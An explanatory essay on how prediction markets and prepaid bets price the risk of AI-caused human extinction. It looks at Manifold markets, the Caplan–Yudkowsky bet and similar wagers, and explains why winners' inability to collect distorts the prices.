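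A Manifold user who could grow their points by 10% a year in other markets should not buy No until Yes reaches about 32%. The pseudonymous Manifold user Scrooge McDuck accordingly finds No unappealing too, and thinks extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls" (*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*). If Yes stays at 5% on Manifold, many No holders are probably hobbyists who accept a poor return.

### Manifold's extinction markets

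The largest of these markets is Martin Randall's, on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. By June 2026 its 1,105 traders had traded Ṁ7.3 million, and Accrue showed a price of 5%. Accrue also showed James Dillard's market on the same event before 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders and Ṁ4.2 million traded. Someone who bought No at 86% in Dillard's market would earn about 0.2% a year if it resolved No. These totals do not show who holds the largest positions.

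Randall's price was also 5% in *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, an undated LessWrong post apparently from around the start of 2025. Traders may have become more worried at just the rate needed to offset the shorter time left, or few of them may have had a reason to change the price. Two readings can't show what happened in between.

The same post found that markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. According to the post, this means forecasters see little risk between 2060 and 2150. Given the returns, the prices may also be similar because nobody gains by correcting a price that settles after everyone now trading has died.

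A market on extinction from any cause shows how weak the correction is. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI, but a commenter named jack on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* noted that it was trading below Randall's market on extinction from AI. If the prices were 4% and 5%, a trader could buy Yes on any cause for 4 points and No on AI for 95. If humanity survived, the trader would collect 100 points, a gain of one point on 99 after several years.

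Jack was not surprised. He said that people often find a specific story more believable than the broader event that includes it, and that the rewards that normally make these markets accurate work against accuracy here. Another comment in the thread, written about seven years before the deadline, called total extinction much less likely than a catastrophe. At the time, Jack was defending a price of 14% as high but not absurd.

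He also described an exception to the payoff problem, in which everyone has been uploaded into computers. The rules count only biological humans, so the market would resolve to Yes and the uploaded winners could collect.

### Two markets by Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research and among the people most convinced that AI will kill everyone, tried to let Yes buyers profit without the world ending. His market on extinction before 2030 is due to be canceled in 2027, when Manifold will return the points people put in. Until then, traders who buy Yes can sell if the price rises and use the profit elsewhere.

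*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reported this market at 13% when Randall's was at 5%. Removing the penalty on Yes may explain some of the gap. But as the post points out, Yudkowsky's readers are also more likely to find his market, and they may be better informed about the risk or just more worried. The design also has a drawback, because no outcome will ever settle the market. The price can stay wrong until the market is cancelled, and traders who hold their positions until then lose nothing.

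His other large market, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, lists 15 explanations for why AGI might turn out well. "Okay" means that existing humans don't die or meet another awful fate, and that the future achieves at least 20% of the value it could have had. The leading answer, at 17%, was that something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being kind. The next, at 15%, was that aligning AI proves easier than Yudkowsky expects.

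These percentages assume a good outcome and divide the probability among possible explanations for it, so they don't include the probability of doom. That assumption also removes the payoff problem, because the market pays only if people are alive to collect. Traders still have to wait until the market closes in 2200, and it is hard to judge which explanation was right.

The market had 559 traders and Ṁ360,000 of volume in one snapshot, about a tenth as much volume per trader as Randall's. In another, presumably later because the totals are higher, Manifold showed 593 traders and Ṁ370,000. Roughly Ṁ10,000 of trading between the two was enough to reorder the leading answers, raising the chance of a slow and gradual path to superintelligence from 8% to 18% and lowering "easier than Yudkowsky expects" from 15% to 9%.

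Traders in this market have also explained their motives, which is rare. A user called Krantz wrote in the Manifold comments that his main aim in these markets was "to convey information to intelligent people that have an influence over research", which is a clear description of an expressive bet. He declined another trader's offer to help him close his position so that he could use the money on questions that resolve sooner. He was also confident that he was right.

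Other comments describe different motives. One user raised an answer from 1% to 8% because they found the idea behind it plausible, which looks like an ordinary forecast. Another thought a price was "way too high" but called the market a Keynesian beauty contest. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition where readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. A trader in such a contest may leave alone a price they believe is wrong, or even buy at it.

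### How the prices compare with other estimates

Manifold's prices on AI catastrophe are mostly above estimates from people who don't trade, whereas we would expect prices below those estimates if the winners' inability to collect were the main influence.

| Estimate from | Event | Chance | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold (Randall) | AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | 5% | 1,105 | June 2026 |
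| Manifold (Dillard) | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| Metaculus | AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 2% | – | October 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1–6% | – | 2022 |
| Survey of AI researchers | AI leads to human extinction | 5% | about 2,700 | 2023 |

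Both Metaculus figures appear on the page for will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024). Jack gave the tournament's range in his comments, and Business Insider reported the survey.

Manifold's price for the next few years is more than twice the Metaculus figure for the rest of the century. Expressive buying could explain this, as could the low returns from betting No and the general tendency of low-priced, long-dated contracts to trade too close to 50%. Manifold's users may also be more worried than Metaculus forecasters.

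Metaculus is not a neutral standard either. It can score a forecast of extinction only if humanity survives, so a user who cared only about points would enter the lowest number allowed. Its forecasts have also conflicted with each other. When *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* appeared, Metaculus users put the existential risk at 50% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and gave AGI roughly even odds of arriving by 2030. Those figures imply a risk of about 25% from early AGI alone, but users gave only a 2% chance to AI reducing the population below 5,000. Existential risk can include disasters that leave many people alive, but such disasters would have to account for nearly all of the difference.

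Survey respondents have no winnings to collect, so that problem can't distort their answers, but they also aren't rewarded for accuracy. The researchers' 5% has no deadline, so it can't be compared directly with a price for 2030. It is also a midpoint between people who disagree widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Business Insider contrasts with the survey, puts the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 99.9%.

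### The prepaid bet

Two people betting on AI catastrophe can partly avoid the problem of collecting winnings afterward if the skeptic pays the believer up front. The believer can spend the money before the catastrophe they expect, and repays it with a premium if the world survives.

The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017) gives the terms. Caplan paid $100 at the start. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030 (GMT). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. He also wins if a person deliberately used an AI to end the world in a specific way, but not if someone built an AI and turned it loose.

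Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't, so he breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. But he also has the use of $100 for almost 13 years. If money earned 2% a year after inflation, the $200 repayment would be worth about $155 in 2017. He would then break even at

1 − 100 / 155 ≈ 35%

At a rate of 5.5% the repayment is worth just $100 in 2017, and the break-even chance is zero.

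So we can't infer Yudkowsky's beliefs from the odds. If he could borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation, an ordinary loan would have been a better deal, and he would not have had to repay that after extinction either. Someone who thought extinction impossible might still have accepted Caplan's terms if they couldn't borrow at a lower rate.

They reveal little about Caplan's estimate either. If he had saved the $100 instead, extinction would have made those savings worthless too. Provided that Yudkowsky pays, the bet is better for Caplan than saving at 2% unless extinction is certain. Caplan describes it as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

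Yudkowsky's stated motive for the bet was to save the world, not to make money. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms required him to mention that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this talent.

### Why prepaid bets are rare

Nobody else took Caplan's offer for about nine years, according to Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Then Greg Colbourn, an investor who expects AI to cause extinction soon, accepted $250 and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. If it does, he will have taken an expensive loan, since doubling the money in under four years amounts to interest of at least 19% a year.

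Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. The skeptic, Vasco Grilo, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will owe €20,000 plus inflation to Grilo or an organization he chooses.

Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to pay, so his expected cost was roughly zero before any return on his investments. But he said his major motive was to signal how seriously he took the danger. He also thought the money would do PauseAI more good in 2024 than twice as much would in 2028.

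Critics in the comments, including Yudkowsky, argued that Colbourn could not gain financially if he had to set the repayment aside. A believer who receives €10,000 and locks up €20,000 has less to spend before the catastrophe. Others suggested a loan, but Colbourn replied that banks refused him because his income was irregular, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might force him to sell if prices fell.

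For Grilo, who put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, the real danger was that Colbourn might not pay. He compared the bet with shares returning 5% a year after inflation. Over 3.67 years it was worth making if he could expect to receive at least

1.05^3.67 / 2 ≈ 60%

of the promised sum, and he expected 90%. The terms therefore had to cover a lot of doubt about repayment, and very little about extinction.

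Several commenters offered to bet against Colbourn, one for up to six figures, but few if any clearly wanted to take his side. He was discussing more bets of similar size, but could not find a good way to guarantee payment. A lawyer's advice suggested that a contract secured on his house might not be enforceable, and escrow would tie up the money. He would also have preferred an opponent who dismissed the whole risk, because a bet against an effective altruist who already worried about AI made a weaker public statement.

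### Do contracts on smaller harms work better?

Winners can collect on these contracts after a smaller disaster, so the contracts largely avoid the payoff problem. Some of the problem remains if a trader thinks a large disaster would probably kill everyone.

Take someone who gives AI an 8% chance of killing everyone, a 2% chance of killing more than 5% of humanity while leaving the exchange in business, and a 90% chance of doing neither. A contract on AI killing more than 5% of humanity has a 10% chance of paying Yes. Counting only the worlds in which this trader could collect, Yes is worth

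0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2 cents

Yudkowsky made the same point in a comment on the Manifold market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. He expected that if AI killed that many people, it would usually kill everyone, and he thought that even half a billion deaths would probably disrupt Manifold. The market was at 5% but had only seven traders.

Scrooge McDuck created a series of markets with lower death-toll thresholds, hoping to trace how the risk falls as the death toll rises. He reasoned that AI disasters might follow the same rough pattern as plagues, wars and financial crises, with many small disasters and a few enormous ones. But if Yudkowsky is right that AI will kill either hardly anyone or everyone, a low price on mid-sized disasters would not show that extinction is unlikely.

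The series also attracted few traders. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reported 28 traders on whether an AI disaster would kill 100,000 people before 2029, and fewer than 15 on each of the other questions. The price was 56% for at least 10,000 deaths and 55% for at least 1,000, although the larger disaster can't be more likely than the smaller one. A user could have bought Yes on 1,000 deaths for 55 points and No on 10,000 for 44, and been guaranteed at least 100 back. Traders would be alive to collect in most of these cases, so the mispricing came from neglect, not the payoff problem.

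Prices also depend heavily on how a market defines a catastrophe. A Manifold market on AI causing either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, which counts deliberate misuse by people, stood at 32%. In Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, which excludes disasters that the AI's operators could reasonably have predicted, the 2030 option was at 3%, with eight traders. Economic damage is also hard to define. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous, technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value, and a reader of the LessWrong post asked whether that would count as a disaster. The post's author thought not, but found two markets whose rules didn't clearly exclude it.

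Contracts on governments' reactions are less affected by the payoff problem, since an emergency ban would leave winners alive to collect and might make extinction less likely. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists Manifold questions on a moratorium on AGI and on military action to slow AI development, and warns that many such markets have little money in them. A moratorium could also follow from job losses or public anger, so the price of a contract on one would not reflect danger alone.

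Another way to let winners collect is to have traders bet on what experts will think. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* pays Yes if the median answer in the next big survey of AI researchers is above 5%, the median in 2022. Its 49 traders put the chance of that at 69%. Winners can be paid on time, but they are paid for predicting researchers' opinions rather than the catastrophe itself.

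The few people who trade such questions sometimes know a great deal. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* recounts how trading on Manifold in May 2023 revealed the existence of a public statement on extinction risk before its release. Bets of about 300 points, then worth $3, made the price jump, and other users kept pushing it back down. When the market's creator also began buying Yes, some users suspected inside information, and others feared the creator planned to settle the market dishonestly.
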